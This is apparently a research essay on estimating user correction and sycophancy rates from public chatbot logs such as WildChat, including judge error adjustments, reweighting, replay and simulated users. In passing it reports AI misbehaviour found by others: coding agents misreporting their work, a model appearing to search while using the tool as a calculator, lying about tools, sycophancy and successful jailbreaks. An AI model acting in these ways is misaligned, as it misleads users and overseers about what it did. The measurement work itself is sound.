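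Differences in how the papers define feedback matter less. Liu and colleagues count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as negative feedback, because it implies that the first plot was incomplete. *WildReward* told its judge to count only strong, explicit evidence and to treat an ordinary follow-up question as neutral. When the researchers read a sample of the labelled messages, about 14% of the neutral ones were questions about the previous reply, and the rest were unrelated new requests. Counting all those questions as feedback would raise the total from 18% to about 29%, which is still far below 92%.

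*WildReward*'s sample isn't representative either. The researchers kept only English and Chinese conversations, and dropped both conversations with histories of more than 20 turns and user messages of fewer than five words. If they applied the five-word minimum to follow-ups, they lost short complaints such as "That's wrong".

Liu and colleagues' results also conflict with each other. Their counts by turn imply feedback in 83% of follow-up turns across both datasets. But they also tested a judge on the hand-labelled conversations and published its average accuracy, weighted by how common each label was. Those weights imply that about 21% of the labels were negative and 2% positive, which is close to *WildReward*'s result. The 88% and 58% for first follow-ups therefore shouldn't be used as rates for either dataset.

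They also don't show that WildChat users complained much more than LMSYS users. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* ran one automatic detector on the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in each dataset. The detector flagged 485 in WildChat and 454 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, it flagged only 34% of multi-turn conversations, so the first 1,000 may not be typical.

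### How much of the feedback is correction?

All three studies use categories drawn from, or similar to, those in one 2024 paper. One of its authors read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in the remaining 223.

| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
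| Asked for something missing from the reply | 24 |
| Said the model was wrong and explained how | 18 |
| Said the model was wrong without explaining | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

Only 31 of the 92 negative cases were corrections, so treating all negative feedback as correction would triple the estimate.

These counts also give a rough rate per turn. LMSYS-Chat-1M averages about one follow-up turn per conversation, but only a third of its conversations have any, so those that do average about three. The 223 conversations would then contain roughly 680 follow-up turns:

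**corrections: 31 ÷ 680 ≈ 5%**

**all negative feedback: 92 ÷ 680 ≈ 14%**

The 14% is close to *WildReward*'s 17%, although the datasets, models and labelling methods all differ. With only 31 corrections, the true rate could easily be 3% or 6% rather than 5%, even if the 223 conversations were of average length. The labels also depend partly on judgement. A second annotator who read 68 of the conversations agreed moderately well on which messages contained feedback (Cohen's kappa was 0.65). When both annotators found feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

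No comparable hand count exists for WildChat. *WildReward*'s 17% is probably too high as an estimate of user corrections, because its negative category also includes frustration and complaints that the model ignored part of a request.

Some messages phrased as corrections don't identify an error. The 2024 paper's example of a correction begins "No, I wanted...", which could introduce either a requirement the model missed or one the user has just thought of. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan, though the first recipe may have been perfectly good.

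A Gemini model filtered out such cases by checking whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. It accepted 47.9% of the feedback. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the 165 decisions they checked, so roughly half of the negative feedback seems to reflect one user's needs or tastes. The conversations came from several public datasets, so the share in WildChat alone could be different.

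Another result from Liu and colleagues seems to support this. They used a reward model, which is trained to score replies, to compare the chatbot's replies before and after a complaint. In WildChat, the later reply scored higher in 74% of cases when the reward model was given the complaint, but in only 29% when it was given just the original request. One explanation is that many users were adding new wishes, so the later reply suited the complaint better than it suited the original request.

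But automatic scoring can miss real improvements. When only one of two replies had fixed the user's problem, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge preferred that reply just 34% to 54% of the time, depending on which model wrote the replies. The 29% may therefore partly reflect poor scoring. The later reply may also have contained only the missing piece, which would look incomplete when judged against the original request.

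### Errors that leave no correction

A user can correct a reply only by sending another message. According to *WildChat*, about 41% of conversations have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. In the 59% with only one turn, the log doesn't show whether the user was satisfied, gave up, or believed a wrong answer. Some of WildChat's heaviest story writers sent the same request again to get a new answer, which also leaves no correction in the log. The WildChat team joined messages into conversations by matching the history sent with each one, so a repeated request would usually look like a new conversation.

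Potts and Sudhof tried to count the failures that users didn't mention. In their sample of 100,000 English WildChat conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 found a failure in 62,557. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those and gave one in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

The 79% figure depends on which conversations the model labeled as failures. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly, but users who got what they needed may also leave without another word. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels, though both could be wrong in the same way about why people leave. Even in multi-turn conversations, where users had a chance to complain, Potts and Sudhof found that half of the failures were invisible.

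The visible failures fit the other studies better. The sample has 13,189 conversations with visible or mixed failures. If nearly all of these had a follow-up message, they make up about 36% of the sample's multi-turn conversations. The 2024 hand count found feedback of some kind in 77 of 223 multi-turn LMSYS conversations, or 35%.

Asking users directly reveals some of what a log misses. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot in which people assessed their own chatbot conversations, participants reported failures in 30% of conversations with follow-ups and 12% of those without. Since 61.5% of the conversations had follow-ups, about a fifth of the reported failures were in conversations without them, where the log could not contain a correction. At the same failure rates, WildChat's larger share of single-turn conversations would raise that fifth to about 37%. Potts and Sudhof's figure is much higher,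 at 79%, partly because the pilot's participants could report only the failures they had noticed. The 37% estimate also leaves out users who noticed a failure but continued the conversation without mentioning it.

Dissatisfaction is hard to detect even when the user replies. In the ChatGPT conversations that Saito and colleagues studied, 17.8% of 824 user messages followed a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying. *WildReward*'s figure is close, at 17%, but it is based on what users wrote rather than how they felt. A judge could flag 17% of messages and still pick mostly the wrong ones. The best of Saito and colleagues' methods scored 33% on a measure where random guessing scores 18%, and their methods often did better when they could compare a message with the user's previous one. A sudden change of subject can signal frustration, but some users are just pasting in the next piece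 of code.

### Story writers, programmers and testers

A user who asks for a darker ending or a longer argument between two characters is giving feedback, but the model hasn't necessarily made a mistake. So a log with a lot of fiction can have plenty of negative feedback but few corrections.

In Potts and Sudhof's sample, creative writing was closely associated with "silent mismatches", in which the model pursued a different goal from the user's and neither side mentioned it. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. A programmer can run the code and see it fail, while a novelist who dislikes a scene may just write their own. *MonitrLLM* found a similar contrast in how often users followed up, which they did in 80% of coding and debugging conversations and 31% of brainstorming conversations.

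Programmers probably raise the correction rate, and story writers probably lower it. Both groups are more common in WildChat than on Bing Copilot, so their effects may partly cancel. The table combines invented correction rates for each kind of conversation with the shares Hicke and Tomlinson measured among low-activity users. It assumes that every kind of conversation has the same number of follow-up turns.

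| | Corrections per follow-up turn | Negative feedback per follow-up turn | WildChat share | Copilot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 2% | 25% | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 12% | 20% | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Everything else | 5% | 12% | 63.9% | 91.4% |

With these rates, users correct the model in 5.4% of follow-up turns in WildChat and 5.3% on Copilot, so the mix makes almost no difference. Negative feedback differs more, at 16.0% in WildChat and 12.9% on Copilot. A researcher who used it to measure correction would wrongly conclude that WildChat's users correct the model about a quarter more often.

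*MonitrLLM* suggests that programmers also send more follow-ups than other people. If so, they affect the correction rate more than their share of conversations would indicate. Doubling their follow-ups in the table raises WildChat's correction rate to 6.2% and Copilot's to 5.6%.

When evaluators test a model by disputing its correct answers, they add corrections that don't point to real errors. If 20 of the 100 corrections in a log are tests of this kind, at most 80 point to real errors, and a judge would have to check every disputed answer to tell which ones.

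Scripts rarely send a second message, so they barely affect the correction rate per follow-up turn. This rate is therefore a better measure than the correction rate per conversation when a log is full of templated prompts.

### Jailbreakers and complaints about refusals

Liu and colleagues found that messages followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones in both datasets. This is consistent with their observation that some users in LMSYS-Chat-1M praised the model after successful jailbreaks. Such praise hardly changes the correction rate, but it makes praise a poor sign of quality. Only about 1% of *WildReward*'s follow-up turns were positive, so a small group of jailbreakers could account for much of the praise in a log.

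Jailbreakers' complaints about justified refusals can also count as negative feedback, but in WildChat they seem too rare to affect the overall rate much. Liu and colleagues found refusals in about 2.5% of sampled LMSYS replies and fewer than 1% of sampled WildChat replies. Refusals were no more common among replies that drew complaints than among other replies.

*WildReward*'s figures support this. *WildReward* built a training set of 186,000 replies, each labeled by how satisfied the user seemed, and a second check found about 572 complaints about justified refusals. The paper's counts of positive labels imply that roughly 131,000 labels are negative, so these complaints make up about 0.4% of the negative labels. The share may be higher in the full log, because the public version of WildChat-4.8M leaves out conversations classed as toxic.

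Those few cases mattered much more when the researchers trained a reward model on the labels. They trained it once with the 572 labels fixed and once without the refusal check, then tested whether each version preferred the better of two replies.

| | With the refusal check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive requests, where refusing was right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless requests, where answering was right | 72.0% | 97.0% |

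Without the check, the reward model seems to have learned to prefer an answer to a refusal almost regardless of the request. That made it better on harmless requests and much worse on sensitive ones. The size of the change may be partly due to chance, since also removing another cleaning step brought accuracy on sensitive requests back up to 39.7%. Still, labeling errors that barely affect an estimated rate can seriously distort a model trained on the same labels.

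The training set can't be used to estimate how often users complain. When a user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed the judge to rate the model's reply instead and label a poor reply a clear rejection, so some "rejections" may come from users who never objected. The 17% comes from a separate set of labels based only on what users wrote.

### Did worse models draw more corrections?

A model that makes more errors gives users more to correct, but only if they notice and decide to say so. For a single reply,

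**correction rate = error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors mentioned + rate of mistaken corrections**

Newer models may make far fewer errors. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 single-turn WildChat prompts to four of them, the share of replies with a failure fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The drop may be somewhat overstated, because Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four models, judged the replies and could have missed the kinds of mistake it makes itself. Potts and Sudhof also report that most of the remaining failures were invisible, but that was almost inevitable with no user message after the reply.

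Suppose users notice and mention a fifth of all failures and never make mistaken corrections. If the failure rate fell from 42% to 10%, corrections would fall from 8.4% of replies to 2%. They would fall to 1% if the remaining errors were subtler and users mentioned only a tenth of them, or to 4% if users had become more demanding and mentioned two-fifths.

Some evidence suggests that users' readiness to complain can affect the amount of feedback more than the number of errors does. The 2024 paper compared its LMSYS sample with conversations with a much weaker chatbot from 2019. In 100 of the older conversations, researchers found 48 errors but only 11 pieces of user feedback. The newer sample had 92 pieces of negative feedback in 223 conversations, or about 41 per 100. The paper suggests that users had come to expect more and could talk to newer models more naturally. The two groups of users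 may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for any one cause.

The two logs also don't show a simple link between errors and complaints. The automatic detector flagged complaints in slightly fewer conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Vicuna wrote about half of the replies, than in WildChat. If only errors mattered, complaints should have been clearly more common in LMSYS-Chat-1M, because a small version of Vicuna scored 6.13 out of 10 in the *WildChat* paper's tests, while GPT-3.5 scored 7.94.

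Weak models can also draw repeated complaints about the same error. If a model fixes an error half the time and the user keeps complaining until it does, each error produces two complaints on average. A model that fixes errors 80% of the time would draw only 1.25. Liu and colleagues' reward model scored the reply after a complaint higher in 74% of WildChat cases but only 58% of LMSYS cases, so repeated complaints were probably a bigger problem on the LMSYS site. Counting conversations with at least one correction avoids counting the repeats, but it doesn't show how persistent users were.

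Current models still draw complaints from people who check their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages from sessions in which an agent had misreported its work, compared with 18% in a comparison sample. Excluding the messages in which users first challenged the false report, the rate in the misreported sessions was still 31%. One user reran the build, tried it with new data and told the agent it was still broken.

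Newer models may also change what people complain about. Potts and Sudhof found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the old prompts, replies that drifted off topic disappeared, but replies that gave more than the user asked for rose from 17% to 28%. Users might then send fewer messages like "You didn't answer my question" and more like "Shorter, please", in which case negative feedback would fall less than corrections.

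### Adjusting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can miss feedback and can also flag messages that contain none. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really contain feedback, and recall is the share of real feedback that the judge flags. If a judge flags F messages, then F × precision of them are correct. Those make up only a fraction of all the real feedback, equal to the recall, so

**true count = F × precision ÷ recall**

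Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their hand-labelled conversations and found that it detected feedback of any kind with 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall. If both rates held across a whole log, the log would contain about 1,700 messages with feedback for every 1,000 the model flagged, because the ratio of precision to recall is about 1.7.

Other tests give very different multipliers:

| Judge and task | Precision | Recall | True count ÷ flagged count |
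|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, any feedback, short extracts | 100% | 69.2% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, any feedback, whole conversations | 61.1% | 35.9% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, negative feedback, whole conversations | 29.9% | 58.2% | 0.5 |
| Mixtral, any feedback, whole conversations | 43% | 58% | 0.75 |

The Mixtral row shows the detector from the 2024 paper, which flagged 134 cases when there were 101. GPT-4o-mini flagged about twice as many negative-feedback turns as it should have. Multiplying its count by 1.7 would therefore make the estimate more than three times too high.

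The 1.7 doesn't apply to a typical log, even for feedback in general, because precision depends on how common feedback is. About 67% of the turns in the test that produced the 1.7 contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini flagged 36% of the turns with feedback and 47% of the turns without it, so it did worse than random guessing.

In a log of 1,000 follow-up turns, 180 of which contain feedback, the same judge would correctly flag about 65 and wrongly flag about 382. Multiplying its total of 447 by 1.7 gives an estimate of about 760 turns with feedback, more than four times the true number.

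A safer formula uses the false-alarm rate, the share of messages without feedback that the judge flags anyway:

**true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)**

This formula works even when feedback is rarer or more common than it was in the test, as long as the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. It can't correct GPT-4o-mini's labels here because the model's recall was lower than its false-alarm rate, so a rise in flagged messages would lower the estimate of real feedback.

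*WildReward* doesn't report the judge's error rates, which are needed to adjust its 17%. If the judge flagged 80% of negative messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, the true share would be about 19%. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the others, the true share would be 10%. The researchers checked by hand and found that most of the messages flagged as negative really were, which makes the higher error rate unlikely. But they checked only 200 messages, and a random sample of that size would contain about 34 flagged as negative.

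The judge's error rates may differ between kinds of conversation as well as between languages. A judge that labels a story writer's "Now make him apologise" as a correction will have a higher false-alarm rate on fiction than on code. To adjust the estimate, researchers would need a few hundred hand-labelled follow-up turns from each kind of conversation.

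## Can filtering, reweighting or replay repair the estimates?

Filtering and reweighting can correct part of the error from WildChat's mix of conversations. Replay, in which a newer model answers the logged messages, can correct part of the error from its old models. OpenAI tested replay on WildChat in June 2026 and typically predicted how often its models misbehaved on ChatGPT to within about a factor of three. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rare failure from a common one, but not a 5% rate from a 10% rate. The test didn't cover sycophancy, and replay can't show how often users would correct a newer model.

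### Removing templated prompts

To remove templated prompts, researchers group conversations that open with the same text, then drop the large groups or keep a few conversations from each. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the first 500 characters. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared only the first 100, ignored differences in spacing, and kept at most five prompts from each group. Applying that limit to Hicke and Tomlinson's 774 templates would keep at most 3,870 of about 1.25 million conversations. Five copies of the Midjourney template would remain, too few to represent all the people who may have pasted it in by hand.

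A filter designed for one study can remove data that another needs. The study that used the limit of five also dropped transcripts shorter than 400 characters, because its aim was to find puzzling behaviour to explain. In a study of sycophancy, that cutoff would remove short exchanges in which someone asked a one-line question and got a flattering or false answer.

Even a perfect filter removes only the scripts. The people who remain are still the ones who chose to use WildChat.

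### Capping conversations per user

Researchers can limit heavy users by grouping conversations by hashed address and picking one at random from each. The result describes the average user instead of the average conversation, which is why fiction's share of English WildChat falls from 34% to 7.1%. They can get the same result, with less random error, by keeping every conversation and averaging the users' own rates:

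**rate per user = (1 ÷ U) × Σ (sᵢ ÷ nᵢ)**

where U is the number of users, nᵢ is how many conversations user i has, and sᵢ is how many of those are sycophantic.

A cap doesn't suit every question. A company that wants to know how many sycophantic replies it sends should let heavy users count for more, because they receive more replies. Calculating the rate with and without the cap is still a useful check. If the two rates are close, the estimate doesn't depend much on a few people.

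If researchers cap the data at one conversation per IP address, someone who used 300 addresses still counts 300 times. They can't apply a cap to LMSYS-Chat-1M because it has no user identifiers.

### Restricting to one kind of task

Restricting a study to one task removes the error caused by differences in the mix of tasks, provided the same classifier selects the conversations from both sources. For example, a researcher who compares relationship advice in WildChat and on Claude doesn't need to know how common such advice is on either. The people asking may still differ, and the result covers only that task.

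The samples can also become very small. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, selected 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M across 16 subjects, of which 62 were about mental health. If a model were sycophantic in 10% of 62 randomly chosen conversations, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points. The actual conversations weren't chosen randomly, because the researchers wanted long exchanges and kept only English conversations in which the user spent at least four turns on one task.

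Changes between models may carry over from one task to another more easily than rates do. Anthropic trained Claude to be less sycophantic about relationships and saw improvements in other kinds of personal guidance too.

### Reweighting to a known population

Reweighting keeps all the tasks but changes how much each one counts. Researchers sort the log into groups, measure the rate in each, and average the rates, weighting them by each group's share of the target population instead of its share of the log. Each conversation counts wᵢ* ÷ wᵢ times, where wᵢ* is its group's share of the target population and wᵢ is the group's share of the log. The table shows some of the weights that make WildChat's low-activity users match Copilot's.

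| Subject | Share in WildChat | Share on Copilot | Weight of each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% | 0.16 |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% | 0.35 |
| Health and medicine | 4.7% | 6.5% | 1.4 |
| Computers and electronics | 2.9% | 9.5% | 3.3 |
| Home and car | 1.2% | 4.9% | 4.1 |
| Travel and tourism | 0.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, but here the loss is manageable. Using all 30 of Hicke and Tomlinson's subjects, 10,000 reweighted conversations would be about as informative as 5,600 unweighted ones. (The share that remains is 1 ÷ Σ(wᵢ*² ÷ wᵢ), or 56%.)

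Reweighting fails when a group is nearly absent from the log. Users took a political position in about 0.27% of WildChat conversations and 5.2% of ShareChat conversations. A random sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations would contain about three such conversations. To match ShareChat, each would have to count about 17 times, so a single mistake by the judge could move the overall rate by 1.7 percentage points. Reweighting couldn't help at all if the sample contained none. The same problem arises with attempts to reach a website, which made up 5% of early Copilot conversations but almost never occurred in WildChat.

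Reweighting also fails when a group's conversations in the log differ from its conversations elsewhere. Suppose relationship conversations make up 2% of a log and 12% of the target population. The model is sycophantic in 10% of those in the log but 25% of those elsewhere, where people tell it more about themselves. Reweighting raises the group's contribution to the overall rate from 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, but the true contribution is 3 points. Reweighting therefore closes only about a third of the gap, and researchers could not detect the remaining error from the log alone.

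Researchers could make the groups more alike by splitting them further, but the groups soon become tiny. Thirty subjects, nine intents and three languages give 810 combinations, or an average of about 12 conversations each in a sample of 10,000. Researchers would also need to know how common each combination is in the target population, and companies usually publish figures for only one characteristic at a time.

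When estimating user correction, the weights should reflect each group's share of follow-up turns. The Copilot figures count conversations and the ChatGPT figures count messages, so neither measures that share directly.

### How replay works

Reweighting changes how much each conversation counts, but the replies still come from the old models. In a replay, researchers cut off a conversation right after a chosen user message and have a newer model write the next reply. A judge grades only that reply. Repeating this for a random sample of the log estimates how often the newer model would misbehave with the same users.

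OpenAI uses replay before releasing models, normally with recent ChatGPT conversations, as it explains in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Outsiders don't have those conversations, so the company also tested whether WildChat could take their place.

### OpenAI's test on WildChat

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed a random sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, regenerating the final reply with five OpenAI models: o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A judge based on GPT-5 Thinking checked each reply for 19 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and eight were misalignment, such as concealing uncertainty or lying about tools.

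The rates predicted from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with the researchers' best estimates of the same rates on ChatGPT, which were based on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. Of the predictions, 95% were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of those estimates. Predictions from WildChat could therefore be badly wrong, but they usually distinguished rare failures from common ones.

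The WildChat replay also partly predicted which models failed more often. For each kind of failure, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by their rates in WildChat and again by their rates on ChatGPT. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The replay even reproduced a new behavior in GPT-5.1, which used its search tool as a calculator while appearing to look something up. The rate was similar in WildChat and on ChatGPT, although the WildChat messages were written years before the model existed.

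The full paper, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives somewhat different figures:

| | Sheahan and Carroll's blog post | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 |
| Kinds of failure | 19 | 20 |
| Average error using WildChat | "Roughly 3x" | 2.44× |
| Agreement on which models were worse | Rank correlation of 0.57 | 63.9% of comparisons between two models |
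| Error for misalignment, judge sees the model's reasoning | 3.6× | 2.5× |
| Error for misalignment, judge doesn't see it | 4.0× | 3.1× |

An error of 2× means the prediction was double or half the ChatGPT rate. The blog post's "roughly 3x" refers to the same three models as the paper's 2.44×, so it is probably a looser description of the same result. For misalignment, Sheahan and Carroll say the figures may differ because they added models. If everything else was the same, the errors for o3 and GPT-5 must have averaged about 5×, twice those of the newer three. The blog post's list of failures also adds biological risk but leaves out sexual content involving minors and awareness of being tested.

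Even replaying recent conversations from ChatGPT itself gave an average error of 1.75×, so WildChat's 2.44× error isn't all due to its users.

Sheahan and Carroll report that predictions from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure as for the others. They associate these six with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps. A few enormous errors probably dominate the 37-fold figure. The six make up most of the eight kinds of misalignment, for which the average error was 3.6×, so a typical agentic prediction can't have been wrong by a factor of 37 or more. The 3.6× probably comes from a kind of average that gives enormous errors less weight.

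The replay itself can cause some of these misses. Williams and colleagues used recent ChatGPT conversations to predict that GPT-5.4 would misuse search as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product. Outsiders who use the API may face larger differences because they lack OpenAI's full set of safeguards.

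### How an unrepresentative log can still predict

Hicke and Tomlinson warn that WildChat doesn't represent typical use and that results based on it may not apply to the average user. OpenAI's results are compatible with that warning, because even a large difference in the mix has a limited effect on most rates.

If a model behaves identically within each subject in WildChat and on Copilot, its overall failure rates can differ only as much as the subjects' shares do. Travel is the subject most under-represented in WildChat, by a factor of 5.3, so a failure that happened only in conversations about travel would be 5.3 times as common on Copilot. A failure that happened only in creative writing would be 6.2 times as common in WildChat, and the rates of one spread across many subjects would differ far less.

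The failure rates in OpenAI's test spanned four orders of magnitude, so estimates that are off by a factor of three or even six still mostly show which failures are common and which are rare. The errors could be larger for agentic work, which barely exists in WildChat. A failure that is common in agentic work could hardly appear in a replay of WildChat conversations.

The same errors matter much more for a single rate. With a threefold error in either direction, a measured sycophancy rate of 9% could correspond to a true rate on ChatGPT anywhere from 3% to 27%. Comparisons between models are safer if WildChat distorts their rates in the same direction, but the paper's 63.9% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing.

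### What the test leaves open for sycophancy

The 19 kinds of failure don't include sycophancy. The closest are reinforcing delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional dependence, both far rarer than the sycophancy Anthropic measured. Even with recent ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues predicted 10.6 cases of emotional dependence per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 but found 32.1. Sycophancy could be easier to predict because it is more common, or harder because it depends heavily on what users reveal and ask for.

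OpenAI's record with fixed tests of sycophancy is mixed. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, sycophancy fell nearly as much on the company's fixed set of messages as in live traffic, according to system card figures quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. But those messages resembled ChatGPT traffic, so this doesn't show that WildChat would track live traffic as well. In 2025, OpenAI's offline evaluations "generally looked good" before it released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for sycophancy, according to *Expanding on sycophancy*.

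OpenAI also tested its own models with its own judge. Because the same judge graded both WildChat and ChatGPT, any failure it consistently missed would be missing from both sets of results. The test shows how well WildChat predicts the judge's verdicts on ChatGPT, which may differ from what a careful human would find. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the ChatGPT conversations are private. Those conversations are also an incomplete sample of ChatGPT use, because Williams and colleagues left out users who had opted out of having their data used to improve models, as well as Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files.

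Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged the models' replies to 10,000 prompts, and the ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, for the 11 models that appeared in both. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with a judge based on o3 and got almost the same ranking. Because o3 is also an OpenAI model, judges from several companies would be a better check.

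### Why replay suits sycophancy better than correction

Replay can test for sycophancy because sycophancy appears in the model's own replies. It works best on a user's first message, because nothing from the old model comes before it. If someone opened a WildChat conversation by asking for an opinion on a poem or on an account of a quarrel, a newer model can respond to the same request.

Conversations in which the user disputes an answer are harder to replay. Even if researchers select only those in which the logged answer was right, the replay tests whether the newer model keeps to an answer it didn't write. Researchers could instead replay the original question and add the user's objection only if the newer model gives the same answer, so that the objection still makes sense.

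User correction is something the user does, and the logged user was reacting to the old model. If the user complained that GPT-3.5 had left out the dates and the newer model includes them, the complaint no longer applies. The log can't show whether the same user would have complained about something else. In symbols,

**new correction rate = old rate × share of old corrections that still apply + rate of new corrections**

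Replay can help with the first part, because a judge can check whether each logged correction still applies to the new reply. Suppose users corrected the old model in 5% of follow-up turns and 30% of those corrections still apply. If users are just as willing to correct the new model, its correction rate is at least 1.5%. Replay can't show how much higher the rate is, because users never saw the new replies and the logs don't include any other corrections they would have made.

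### Can simulated users fill the gap?

Researchers can have a language model play the user and write the missing message. This works for estimating user correction only if simulated users object when real ones would.

Huang (2026) tested this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, using WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Several models wrote the user's next message, and an LLM judge checked the simulated and real messages for pushback. The table covers only cases where the user replied.

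| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

GPT-6 Luna objected equally often whether the chatbot had agreed or disagreed with it. Like real users, Claude Sonnet and Opus objected more often when the chatbot had disagreed with them, but overall they objected far more often than real users did. Haiku came closest to the real rates, although Huang ran the Claude models on only about 200 conversations.

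When the chatbot endorsed a position that an LLM judge considered wrong, real users pushed back 12% of the time, while GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 58% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna argued against the position it was supposed to hold. A researcher who used Luna to estimate how often users correct chatbots would get a rate that is far too high.

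Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall pushback rate closer to that of real users, but Luna still pushed back about equally often in both situations. Huang's rates for real users shouldn't be used as general estimates either, because the study selected clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, users pushed back only 8% to 10% of the time.

Other studies found that simulated users are easier to please than real ones. Liu, Yun and colleagues compared seven simulators with their 1,000 real conversations and found that simulated users gave much more positive feedback. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six simulators based on ordinary chatbots wrote between 309 and 2,102. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that chatbots succeeded in 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people, but in up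 to 77.8% with some simulated customers.

Simulated conversations also tend to run longer than real ones. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), the real WildChat conversations averaged 4.31 turns. Conversations from simulators given only a description of the user or task averaged 6.5 to 8.6 turns, and those from one that also received a length limit averaged 4.45. Extra turns give a simulated user more chances to correct the model, which would raise the correction rate per conversation.

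The closest match in Liu, Yun and colleagues' comparison was UserLM, a model trained on WildChat, but it had an advantage because some of the test conversations also came from WildChat. It would also reproduce WildChat's skew, since it learned from the same fiction writers, programmers and jailbreakers. Simulators can also misrepresent particular groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users substituted least well for speakers of African American English and Indian English.

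*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable and concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants. They may be good enough for comparing assistants on the same tasks, because an error that affects every assistant equally doesn't change the ranking. But estimating how often users correct a model requires an accurate rate, and current simulators vary too much to provide one unless researchers first check them against real replies from the target population.

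### What a study should report

Readers can judge an estimate from these logs only if the study reports:

- which release it used, what it removed as duplicates or templates, and how much that removed
- what counted as sycophancy or correction, and how many conversations gave the model or user a chance to show it
- the rate per conversation and, for WildChat, per hashed address, with margins of error that allow for repeated conversations from the same address
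- the rate and sample size for each language, model and kind of task, so that others can reweight the results
- how often the judge missed real cases and raised false alarms, measured against human labels for each language and kind of task
- for a replay, the model, the date, any hidden instructions, and whether the conversation included replies from the old model.

Huang's study follows several of these practices. It reports that keeping one conversation per user barely changed its main result. It also compares its judge with others and reports that the main effect almost disappeared with one of them. On a separate set of disagreements, its judge caught only about 45%, so the measured rates of pushback may be too low.

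A clear result, with invented numbers, might read: "After we removed templated prompts, users disputed a correct answer in 400 of 50,000 English conversations from WildChat's first release. When we replayed those disputes through the API in November 2026, the new model abandoned the logged answer in 80 (20%). The disputes came from 310 hashed addresses, and the average rate per address was 17%. Compared with human labels, our judge found 85% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 3% of the others."
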